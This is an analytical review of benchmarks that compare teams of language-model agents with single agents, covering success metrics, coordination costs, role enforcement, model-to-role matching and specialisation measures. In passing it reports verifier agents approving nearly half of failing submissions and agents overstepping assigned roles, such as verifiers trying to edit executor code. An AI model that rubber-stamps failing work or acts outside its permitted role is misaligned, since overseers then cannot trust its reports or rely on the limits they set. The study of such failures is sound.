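There are 30 tasks, ten at each of three levels of communication. Liu and colleagues ran each task with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents. They also varied whether the agents communicated by private messages, broadcasts or a shared file store. With three open-weight models from 2025, this makes 30 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,620 experiments, each run once.

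| Level | What the tasks require | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One agent can collect a partial result from each of the others, as in the global maximum | 62.0% | 27.4% | 20.7% |
| II | Neighbours pass results along, as in keeping a running total over a long list | 35.1% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| III | Any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting the whole list | 11.7% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
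| All | | 36.9% | 16.9% | 8.2% |

The percentages are success rates. For one run with $N$ agents, the success rate is the share of them that get the answer right:

$$S=\frac{\text{number of agents with }\hat y_i=y^*}{N}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is agent $i$'s answer and $y^*$ is the true one. If Agent 2 hears only from Agents 0 and 1 and submits 88, while the others submit 91, then $S$ is 0.8. Liu and colleagues call a run successful only if $S=1$, but their published success rates seem to be averages of $S$. DeepSeek's rates on single tasks include 99% and 52%, which six pass-or-fail runs could not produce.

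A team can score above zero without cooperating. If each agent in the example submitted its own maximum, Agent 3 would be right and $S$ would be 0.2, or 0.5 with only two agents. In the voting task, where the agents look for the majority choice, many shards may have the same winner as the whole vote, so agents holding those shards could answer correctly on their own. DeepSeek scored 100% on that task under all three ways of communicating. Only a comparison with agents that never communicate would show how much of that score required teamwork.

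### Close answers and correct ones

Silo-Bench also gives partial credit. The partial correctness score is the average of a quality score $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for each agent:

$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i$$

On Level I, the measure is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the truth. On Level II, it is the share of elements that each agent computes correctly in its part of the data. On Level III, it is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence as a share of the whole sequence's length.

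DeepSeek's partial correctness on Level I was 88.0%, against a success rate of 62.0%. An agent can come close to the right answer without the information it needs. With a tolerance of three, Agent 2's answer of 88 would count as close to 91, although Agent 2 never heard from the agent that held the answer. The 26-point gap is therefore weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues claim for their view that the agents had gathered nearly all the information they needed and then failed to combine it.

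The 88% may also be too high. DeepSeek's partial correctness averages 58.5% across the three levels but 47.4% across the three ways of communicating, although both averages should cover the same runs.

The logs show more directly what went wrong. Liu and colleagues classified 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 112 runs an agent submitted before it had heard from enough of the others. For example, one agent submitted a checksum after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. In 90 runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Many runs had more than one of these faults. The most common fault therefore occurred before the agents had complete data to combine, apparently because they didn't recognise when they had heard enough.

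### Relative coordination cost

A low team score could just mean that the problem is hard. To separate difficulty from coordination, Liu and colleagues gave one agent all the data and calculated the relative coordination cost:

$$\mathrm{RCC}=1-\frac{\mathrm{SR}(k)}{\mathrm{SR}(1)}$$

$\mathrm{SR}(k)$ is the success rate of $k$ agents and $\mathrm{SR}(1)$ that of a single agent with the same total data. An RCC of 0 means that splitting the data cost nothing, and an RCC of 1 means that the team never succeeded. The results for GPT-OSS-120B include these:

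| Number of shards | Level I: one agent | Level I: team | RCC | Level III: one agent | Level III: team | RCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 33% | 60.0% | 9.0% | 85% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The single agent's score also falls steeply, because the total data grows with the number of agents. Raw team scores at different sizes therefore mix the effects of more agents and more data. RCC corrects for this, though it becomes unstable when the single agent rarely succeeds.

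The RCC is uncertain because the team scores used to calculate it don't match the main results for the same model. Two-agent teams average 61.7% over the three levels in the scores used for RCC, but 34.4% in the main results. The average RCC would be about 31% with the higher score and 61% with the lower one. Either way, two agents do much worse than one agent with all the data.

The benchmark also measures communication density, the number of messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents. For DeepSeek, density fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with 100. Each agent in the larger team has 99 possible partners, so messages per agent rose from about three to about 14, even though Liu and colleagues conclude from the lower density that agents interact less just when they need to interact more. A perfect star for finding the global maximum, in which every other agent sends its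 number to a central agent and receives the answer back, would have a density of only 0.02 with 100 agents.

### Is the silo artificial?

One objection is that nobody would split these problems up in practice. A shard averages 312 tokens, so even 100 shards come to about 31,000, a quarter of each model's 128,000-token context. A single fully informed agent did better than a GPT-OSS-120B team in all 18 comparisons. The agents also cannot run code, although a one-line program could find the maximum.

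I think the objection is right that Silo-Bench can't show that these problems need a team, or that teams can get around the limits of a model's context, which is part of its stated motivation. For that, the data would have to be too large for one context. But the benchmark can still measure how well agents pool information that is already divided for other reasons, such as access rules or ownership by different organisations. In those cases, a single fully informed agent isn't a real alternative, so its score serves only as a ceiling for the team's.

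*TeamBench* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters. It divides permissions instead of data among a planner, an executor and a verifier, and the software enforces what each may do. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed *TeamBench*'s results for six models on 28 tasks. The full team passed 13.4 points more often than a single agent that had not seen the specification. Against a single agent with full information, the team still led by 35.4% to 15.9% under the default grader. Most of that lead arose because single agents often failed to write the sign-off, a formality that the verifier normally handles. When failures of this kind were counted as passes, the team scored 36.0% and the single agent 31.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

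### Hidden profiles

A better test of pooling would use a problem that is easy for an agent with all the facts. Psychologists have long used such problems, called hidden profiles, to study human groups. The facts everyone shares favour the wrong choice, while facts held by single members favour the right one.

Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four are given the same three strengths of candidate A and the same one strength of candidate B, and each is also given a different further strength of B. Each agent therefore has three strengths for A and two for B, but the group has five for B. If the agents discuss only the information they were all given, they will agree on A, and the discussion will seem to support that choice.

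In August 2026, Anthropic ran tests of this type in which groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment and property buying. It ran 400 episodes per model, and a group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option. Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while those on the other Claude models succeeded 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

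If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, at least three would have chosen the better option 31% of the time (5 of 16 cases). Most of the models scored near or below that level, as we would expect if the shared facts misled them. The high solo scores rule out the possibility that the decisions themselves were too hard, whereas Silo-Bench's results can't rule this out for its larger problems.

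The vote doesn't show where the discussion failed. An agent may never mention its private fact, or the others may give the fact too little weight once they hear it. Counting how many private facts reach the discussion would distinguish these failures. Mythos 5's large lead is also a reason not to use Silo-Bench's scores to estimate what current models can do.

### Six team designs against one agent

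Most real tasks have no silos, so the practical question is whether a team does better than one agent that can see everything. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built BenchAgent to compare published team designs using the same model (GPT-4.1, from April 2025), tools and scoring. Each design made three attempts at a set of 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, coding and similar skills.

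| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per question, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.65% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent. It led by 3.05 points, but about two thirds of its net gain came from BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Without those questions, its lead would be about 1.2 points.

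The comparison matches the model, the tools and the step limit for each agent call, but not the total budget. The three weakest teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so part of their deficit may come from doing less work. This explanation doesn't apply to ChatEval and LLM-Debate.

Fu and colleagues found that discussion can make answers worse. They compared the first expert's answer with the team's final one on 371 school mathematics problems from a ChatEval run. The team turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6.

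The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require searching the web and reading files. Jarvis solved 46.67% of them, compared with 37.58% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. EvoAgent solved slightly fewer tasks than the single agent. Each design ran only once on GAIA, but the reversal is still a good reason not to treat "one of six" as a general result about teams.

Instead of using a team, one can sample several answers from one model and take the most common answer. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that this method often beat automatically designed teams at less than a tenth of the cost.

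Teams sometimes outscore single agents by a wide margin. In *ST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, a single GPT-5 agent scored 11.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 32.0. The team scored higher mainly because it produced usable results more often. When both did, the quality was similar. The team workflows had also been trained on the benchmark's reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several agents.

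### The price of a team with current models

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested much newer models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on building 50 web applications from specifications. In the team version, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. The score is the share of tests the finished application passes. Costs are means per application, and times are medians.

| Model and reasoning effort | One agent | Team |
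|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Most of the extra money went on rereading, because the software resends each subagent's own copy of the specification and its working notes to the model at every call.

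The table also shows why a buyer needs more than a comparison between a team and a single agent running the same model. GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team clearly beat its single agent, but one Opus agent at medium effort scored 6.6 points higher than that team for about a dollar more. The Opus agent also cost less than both maximum-effort versions of GPT 6 Sol and scored slightly higher than either.

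GPT 6 Sol at maximum effort finished faster with a team than alone, because its lead assigned parallel work within the first few minutes. Opus teams took longer than a single agent, because their lead usually wrote a shared plan and then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

### Independent attempts

Comparing five agents with one leaves open whether communication helped or whether five attempts were simply better than one. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, separate the two with a pair of measures. Team@k is the success rate of $k$ agents that share a log and files, and best@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent agents succeeds. From $n$ solo runs with $s$ successes, they calculate

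$$\text{best@}k=1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ runs drawn from the pool are all failures. In one game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded in 6 of 64 runs. At least one of three independent agents would therefore succeed 1 − (58×57×56)/(64×63×62) = 26% of the time. Teams of three that could communicate succeeded 90% of the time.

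Over all 25 games, team@3 was 4.6% and best@3 was 1.4%. With five agents, the figures were 8.0% and 2.2%. Matching the team of three would take 13 independent agents, and matching the team of five would take 33. Two games account for more than four fifths of the larger team's successes, so these figures could be quite different on another set of games. Newer models also solve this benchmark easily, so the result is evidence about communication, not about the current limits of agents.

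By the end, teams had used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. Park and colleagues therefore also tested the teams against larger numbers of independent agents, and found that matching the teams this way would take 3.8 times the tokens of the team of three and 4.9 times those of the team of five. This is strong evidence that communication did more than provide extra attempts.

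The advantage depended on each agent being allowed enough tokens or actions. Independent agents did better up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent. In one game, a team of five with the normal number of actions per agent won 15% of the time, while one agent with five times the normal number never won. When the five had to split the normal number of actions for one agent, they did worse than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with less reliable feedback on partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

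An even stricter baseline assumes a perfect judge that always picks a correct answer if one of the independent agents found it. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) compares its team with this baseline, which it calls a "routing oracle". On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, the team scored 60.8%, about ten points above the oracle, so it must have solved some problems that no member solved alone. A matched single-agent control scored 43.3% on AIME, but it tied with the team at 39.4% on a harder competition, HMMT 2026.

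Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, shows why comparisons should match both scope and tokens. The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents, but only about 3 times as many per token. Excluding the swarm's finds outside the separate agents' directories, while still counting all its tokens, reduces the per-token lead to roughly 1.5 times. Only 12 flaws appeared in both searches, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found.

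### Amdahl's law

Even perfect cooperation can't speed up work that has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup with $s$ workers when a fraction $p$ of the work can run in parallel:

$$\text{Speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If a task has 20 one-minute subtasks, 18 of them independent and two that must run in order, one agent needs 20 minutes and five agents need 2 + 18/5 = 5.6 minutes, a speedup of 3.6. If only ten subtasks are independent and the other ten must run in order, five agents need 12 minutes, a speedup of 1.7, and no number of agents could finish in under ten minutes.

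Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, using one to five agents on sets of 20 programming subtasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. They varied how many subtasks depended on one another. When they assigned the subtasks in advance, speedups followed the order the law predicts, with the largest on the most parallel sets and almost none on the most serial. The typical speedup on the most parallel sets was 2.19, below the theoretical limit.

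Teams were slower and failed more tests when the agents chose their own subtasks. The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned work and 0.88 with self-chosen work, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent. Agents overwrote one another's files and started subtasks before the earlier ones were ready, and median test failures rose from 4 to 19. The one benefit was that agents lost less time waiting for a slow teammate.

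Teams used the most extra tokens where the law allows the smallest speedup. On the most serial sets, teams with assigned work used, on average, 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly a team can do a fixed amount of work, but not how good the result can be. It also doesn't cover cases like the ARC-AGI-3 games, where one agent's discovery changes what the others try.

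### When the extra agents pay for themselves

For tasks where a program can score every attempt, a simple model explains much of this. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, treat each run, by an agent or by a team, as one draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $N$ draws is

$$\mu+\sigma a_N$$

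where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. A team of ten costs as much as ten agents, so it has to raise the mean by enough to make up for having a tenth as many draws.

On a machine-learning task called Graph Node Classification, a single Qwen3.8-27B agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. Teams of ten, which shared a forum and had no manager, averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score from ten independent agents is 52.1 + 11.8 × 1.54 = 70.3, which is below the team average. With 100 agents, the expected best score is 81.7 if they work independently and 92.1 if they work in ten teams.

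Wang and colleagues tested 12 long tasks, from proving theorems to speeding up code for graphics processors. One team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on eight tasks, and the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks. Teams helped most on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, the best of 100 agents scored 19.0 and the best team scored 54.8. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that one agent already did well.

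Wang and colleagues found that a single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where they compared the two, though they ran the largest teams only a few times. Agents copied their teammates' best solutions, which helped small teams but made large ones converge on one approach. A single large team also makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from luck the way several teams can.

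The model correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would do better on nine of the 12 tasks. It works less well when many runs fail or scores reach a ceiling. Without a program to score the attempts, there is no simple way to pick the best one.

Kimi-Linear Decode, one of the two tasks where independent agents won, involved speeding up part of a language model. Working in a team raised the average score from 0.724 to 1.334. But single agents' scores varied so much that the best of 100 beat the best of ten teams by about 8%.

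## Measuring how roles are assigned and whether they matter

A team can beat a single agent for reasons unrelated to who does what, such as more attempts or more tokens. Designers still give most agents a role, expecting an agent that only plans and another that only checks to do better work than two that do everything. To find out whether they are right, a benchmark has to measure the roles themselves. It can test three different abilities:

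- Performing a given role. The designer writes the roles and the agents carry them out, as in MultiAgentBench, *TeamBench* and EntCollabBench, a simulated company that Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026).
- Matching agents to roles. The designer still writes the roles, but who fills them can change. In AgentCARD, which Jiang, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), researchers try different models in each role. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let agents vote for a leader.
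- Inventing roles. The agents decide which roles the job needs. SwarmBench's orchestrator does this for its helpers, and agents did it for themselves in an experiment by Dochkina that a later section covers.

### Roles that software enforces

When a role exists only in a prompt, one agent can take over another's work, as Fixer did in the one-agent run of the repair. TeamBench limits this by running each role in a separate container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools.

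| Role | Full requirements | Project files | Can run commands | Can approve the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads them | No access | No | No |
| Executor | Sees only a short brief | Reads and edits them | Yes | No |
| Verifier | Reads them | Reads them | No | Yes |

The agents can send each other messages, but no single agent can read the full requirements, change the project and also approve the result. In 161 of the 851 task templates, critical requirements appear only in the full specification, so the Executor can learn them only from a teammate.

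The benchmark compares five conditions. A solo agent has every permission, and a restricted agent has the Executor's permissions but no teammates. The other three are the full team, the team without its Planner and the team without its Verifier. A role's contribution is the full team's score minus the score without that role. TeamBench also defines a "teamwork necessity index":

$$\mathrm{TNI}=\frac{S_{\text{team}}-S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\;S_{\text{solo}}-S_{\text{restricted}})}$$

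Suppose the solo agent scores 0.8, the restricted agent 0.4 and the team 0.7. The index is then 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the team recovered three quarters of what the restricted agent lost by not seeing the requirements. The 0.05 stops the index from becoming huge when the solo and restricted scores are almost equal. The index measures how well a team copes when the agent doing the work can't read the requirements. Despite its name, it doesn't show that a task needs a team, since the solo agent does the whole task alone.

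The main test of the roles used Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks and gave partial credit for each check the work passed. Adding the Planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, and adding the Verifier lowered it by 5.5. The full team scored 0.5 points more than the solo agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Verifiers often approved bad work. In a separate set of runs with three models, they approved 49% of the failing submissions on which they gave a verdict. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. The test that found the Verifier harmful used Gemini 3 Flash, the least reliable of the three. Human Verifiers were no stricter, approving the work in all 11 sessions with three-person teams even though it passed only 60% of the checks on average.

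The paper says the Verifier lowered the score by editing the work, but the Verifier can only read the project files. It can, however, trigger another round of work by the Executor, so a more likely explanation is that Verifiers sent back work that was nearly right and the Executor made it worse. Wrongly approving work can't explain the lower score, because the same work would go through without a Verifier.

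The paper also reports that teams help most on tasks where solo agents do poorly. The team led by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks with the lowest solo scores, but trailed by 7 to 10 points on the three highest fifths. Some of this pattern would appear even if a second solo run replaced the team. Scores vary from run to run, so the lowest fifth includes tasks on which the solo agent was unlucky, and a second run would tend to score higher on them. It would also tend to score lower on tasks where the first run was lucky. Sorting the tasks by one solo run and comparing the team with a different solo run would remove this effect.

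### Roles that exist only in a prompt

TeamBench also compared enforced roles with roles set only by a prompt, using 25 tasks and models from three companies. In the prompt-only setup, the agents shared their tools and message history. Pass rates were similar, at 42.7% with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement, although a test of this size could miss a difference of several percentage points.

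The agents behaved differently, however. Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times under prompts and 72 times under enforcement. The paper emphasises this 3.6-fold gap, but editing the Executor's code is only one way of breaking a role. Cases in which the Executor did the planning rose from 261 under prompts to 416 under enforcement, perhaps because an Executor that can't see the requirements has more to work out. Overall, agents broke their roles in 6.4% of turns under prompts and 6.2% under enforcement, so enforcement mostly changed which rules they broke.

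A job title alone seems to do very little. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, asked GPT-4o mini to write machine-learning programs for five datasets. Some prompts gave it no role, and others called it a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. On one dataset, the programs' F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 65.3 with no title and 65.0 to 65.8 with the four titles. Instructions describing how an expert would do the work raised it to about 95. This test used single agents and ran each version once, so it is weak evidence about dividing work within a team. Results may also differ on longer jobs, and a later section returns to the role prompts in Anthropic's game-building test.

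### Deleting the roles and keeping the team

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested the division of labour by deleting a team's role instructions. One model plays all three members of the team, a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which take turns in that order. One pass through the three is a cycle, and a run lasts at most six cycles. If the Reviewer approves the current answer, the answer goes to an outside evaluator that knows the solution. The evaluator ends the run if the answer is right and otherwise returns a verdict and a hint. If the Reviewer withholds approval, the team continues without the evaluator's feedback.

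In the role-free version, all three agents received the same instruction to continue the work and give their current best answer, but the third agent still decided whether to submit. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B on competition mathematics. They also tested the first two on college science.

Without roles, the division of labour almost vanished. On the mathematics problems, the share of first cycles in which all three agents gave their own final answer rose from at most 0.120 to at least 0.846. Most of the rise came from the Planner, which seldom answered when its instructions forbade it to and nearly always answered without that instruction. Part of the rise reflects the new prompt, which asks every agent for an answer.

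Yet the roles did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for Gemma, about the same for Llama, and 5 points higher without roles for GPT-OSS.

The role-free team also recovered from a wrong first answer more often in all five combinations of model and subject. With Gemma on mathematics, it recovered in 61% of such runs, compared with 22% for the team with roles. Its final accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 84.6%.

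Much of this gap seems to come from the Reviewer's power to hold back an answer. In Gemma's mathematics runs with a wrong first answer, the team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers and the role-free team 3.20. The team with roles submitted nothing in 84 of its 316 such runs, so the evaluator graded its answer only at the end. Yang and colleagues then repeated 400 problems with the same role prompts, changing only the submission rule so that the team's answer was submitted in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. Recovery rose from 20% to 61%. This was one run with one model, but the effect is large.

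The roles did lead the agents to specialise and the team to call the evaluator less often. Fewer calls would be valuable if each one cost money or took an expert's time. The roles may also have helped the team use each verdict slightly better. After equal numbers of verdicts, the recovery rate was 0.9 percentage points higher for the team with roles, a difference well within what chance could produce. The difference grew to 2.9 points and became statistically significant when Yang and colleagues corrected a fault in how their software had recorded answers.

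Simply deleting the role prompts in this experiment would have made roles look much more useful, because the evaluator's hints reached the agents through a slot in those prompts and would have been deleted too. Gemma's team with roles recovered 22% of the time, compared with only 5% for its role-free team when that team received neither verdicts nor hints. Anyone who tests roles by removing prompts therefore needs to check what else the prompts contained.

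Enforcing the roles more strictly didn't raise final accuracy either. In another version, a fixed message format gave the Planner no field for an answer. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of runs never finished because the agents kept producing invalid messages.

All these teams used one model for every role, and the role-free comparison gave all the agents the same information. A Planner in such a team has no information that the Executor lacks. The results are good evidence against splitting a mathematics problem among three copies of one model, but they don't apply to teams whose members have different information, permissions or abilities.

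### Hand-offs between departments

EntCollabBench tests roles that come with different permissions. Its simulated company has 11 agents in six departments, including human resources, engineering and customer service. An agent in human resources can use that department's records system but must ask a developer to change any code. The software hides other departments' main tools and rejects calls that lack the right identity token.

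Each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments. The instruction specifies the goal and the starting agent, but the agents have to work out whose job each part is. They pass on work through delegation tools, which send a request to a named colleague and return the result. In 100 of the tasks, the agents approve or reject requests under company policy and data-protection law.

Three language models vote on whether each agent did its part, using a reference solution, the recorded actions and the changes to the company's databases. A task passes only if every agent named in the reference solution passes. The judges accept equivalent ways of doing a step, but a team that found a valid solution involving different agents could still fail. The benchmark therefore tests whether agents can work within an existing organisation but can't reward them for finding a better one.

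DeepSeek V4 Pro did best, completing 62.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 52.7% and GPT-5.4 42.3%. When the judges scored each agent's part separately, the strong models often passed more than 80% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude from this gap that coordination is the main difficulty, but a gap of this size can arise without any coordination problem. If three agents each do their part correctly 85% of the time, independently of one another, all three succeed in 0.85³ = 61% of tasks.

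The pattern of failures is better evidence. On 40 longer workflow tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the tasks. These tasks have three stages on average, and failing one stage automatically fails the later ones. If each task has exactly three, at least 14 of the 20 failed tasks must have failed only the last stage, in which agents typically send messages, book meetings and close the case.

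The agent that maintains the company's knowledge base was also considerably more successful when it started a task itself than when it received one from a colleague. Colleagues sometimes forgot to delegate, or asked it to publish an article without sending the text. Agents also made serious mistakes within their own roles. When they couldn't find a record they had to update, some created a new one, leaving a wrong entry in the database. The main results include no comparison with one agent that has all the permissions, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from dividing the work.

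### Which model should fill which role

AgentCARD keeps the roles fixed and varies which model fills each one. Jiang and colleagues ran all 16 pairings of four models as planner and executor on five existing benchmarks. They also tested smaller open-weight models.

To find out which role limits a team, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let $a_{xy}$ be the team's accuracy with planner $x$ and executor $y$, where each is either a weak model ($W$) or a strong one ($S$). The values of upgrading the planner and the executor are

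$$\phi_P=\tfrac12(a_{SW}-a_{WW})+\tfrac12(a_{SS}-a_{WS})$$

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12(a_{WS}-a_{WW})+\tfrac12(a_{SS}-a_{SW})$$

Each formula averages the gain from upgrading one role when the other role has a weak model and when it has a strong one. On FinanceBench, which asks questions about financial documents, Qwen3.5-4B was the weak model and Qwen3.5-27B the strong one:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
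|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Upgrading the planner is worth ½(−8.7) + ½(−2.7) = −5.7 points, and upgrading the executor is worth ½(31.3) + ½(37.3) = 34.3 points. Together they equal the 28.6 points gained by upgrading both. On this benchmark, money is better spent on the executor. On MedAgentBench, which involves looking up and acting on medical records, the same upgrade was worth 29 points for the planner and 3 for the executor.

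The same models can also do better or worse depending on which role each one has. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, MiniMax M2.7 executed plans that GLM-5.1 wrote and GPT-5.4 checked, and the team scored 83.8%. When GPT-5.4 wrote the plans and GLM-5.1 checked them, the score was 75.3%.

On the software repairs in SWE-bench Lite, a team with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax M2.7 as executor scored 44 points more than a mix of the two single-model teams would have scored for the same money. According to the paper's introduction, reversing the pair loses 36 points, but the detailed results give 8.1 for the reversed pair and attribute the 36-point loss to Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1.

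Jiang and colleagues also found that mixed teams offered the best trade-offs between cost and accuracy. But 12 of the 16 pairings are mixed, so a mixed team would often come top even if mixing made no difference.

TeamBench ran a similar comparison, trying all 27 ways to put three models into its three roles. The best team, with Gemini 3 Flash as Planner and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other two roles, passed 20 of its 75 runs (26.7%) for $20.52. An all-Haiku team passed 17 of 75 (22.7%) for $39.58. The saving is substantial, but the difference in success is only three passes. The ranking of the 27 teams also changed a great deal between repetitions, with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28. These results are therefore weak evidence about which model belongs in which role.

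In both benchmarks the researchers, not the agents, choose who fills each role.

### Agents that elect a leader

Faulkner and colleagues let agents vote on who fills one role. In their simulation, eight agents share a stock of a renewable resource for up to six cycles. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and the stock collapses if the group takes too much. Four of the agents are candidates, with personalities that range from altruistic to competitive. Each cycle, the candidates propose policies and the other agents vote. The winner sees how much everyone actually took, writes a report and opens the group's discussion.

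Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Leaderless groups also lacked a policy and a leader's report, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting. Groups with elected leaders harvested 16.7% more in total than groups with a fixed leader.

That smaller gain depends on averaging good and bad fixed leaders. The table shows total harvests for GPT-4o when its instructions encouraged honesty.

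| Leadership | Average total harvest |
|---|---|
| None | 118.09 |
| Elected | 178.55 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.20 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.62 |

A prosocial leader, who tries to maximise the group's reward, did better when the designers appointed it than when it was elected. Elections mainly protected groups from bad leaders. Voters were good at rejecting them, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

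The groups also differed in make-up. A group that elected its leader had four agents with special personalities, all of whom drew on the stock, while a group with a fixed leader had one. Altruists took very little, so they could have helped a group survive even when they lost the election. A cleaner test of voting would keep the same four candidates and choose the leader at random. The designers also wrote the leader's duties and the candidates' personalities, so the agents couldn't decide whether they needed a leader or what powers it should have.

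### A measure of specialisation

If agents can invent roles, a benchmark needs a way to detect roles that have no names. One suitable measure comes from *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether initially identical image networks come to specialise in different kinds of picture. The version here applies the paper's formulas to teams of agents.

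Let $T$ be the type of a task, $A$ the agent that handles it and $K$ the number of agents. The entropy $H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$ measures how uncertain we are about which agent will handle a task. The mutual information $I(A;T)$ measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know the task's type. The two scores are

$$\text{Specialisation}=\frac{I(A;T)}{\min\{H(A),H(T)\}}\qquad\text{Utilisation}=\frac{H(A)}{\ln K}$$

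Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose two agents handle 50 browser tasks and 50 coding tasks:

| Case | $H(A)$ | $I(A;T)$ | Specialisation | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split: one agent does all the browser tasks, the other all the coding | ln 2 | ln 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One agent does everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random split: each agent does 25 tasks of each type | ln 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When one agent does everything, the specialisation formula gives 0/0, which we count as 0. The table shows that a benchmark needs utilisation to distinguish this team from one that shares the work at random, and specialisation to distinguish the random split from the clean one.

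Specialisation can also be high when one agent is nearly idle. If there are 98 browser tasks and two coding tasks, and each of two agents does only one type, specialisation is 1 but utilisation is only 0.14. The mix of tasks causes this imbalance, so a benchmark should include similar numbers of each type.

Unlike final-answer grading and MultiAgentBench's KPI, the measure distinguishes the two runs of the repair. If we label each of the six calls as browser work, code search or editing, the divided run scores 1 on specialisation and 0.92 on utilisation. The one-agent run scores 0 on both.

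However, six calls are too few for a reliable score. With two agents and two tasks of each type, assigning every task by coin toss produces a perfect split one time in eight. A benchmark should therefore compare each team's score with the scores that random assignment would give. It should also label the task types before the run, because labels based on what the agents did would make almost any team look specialised.

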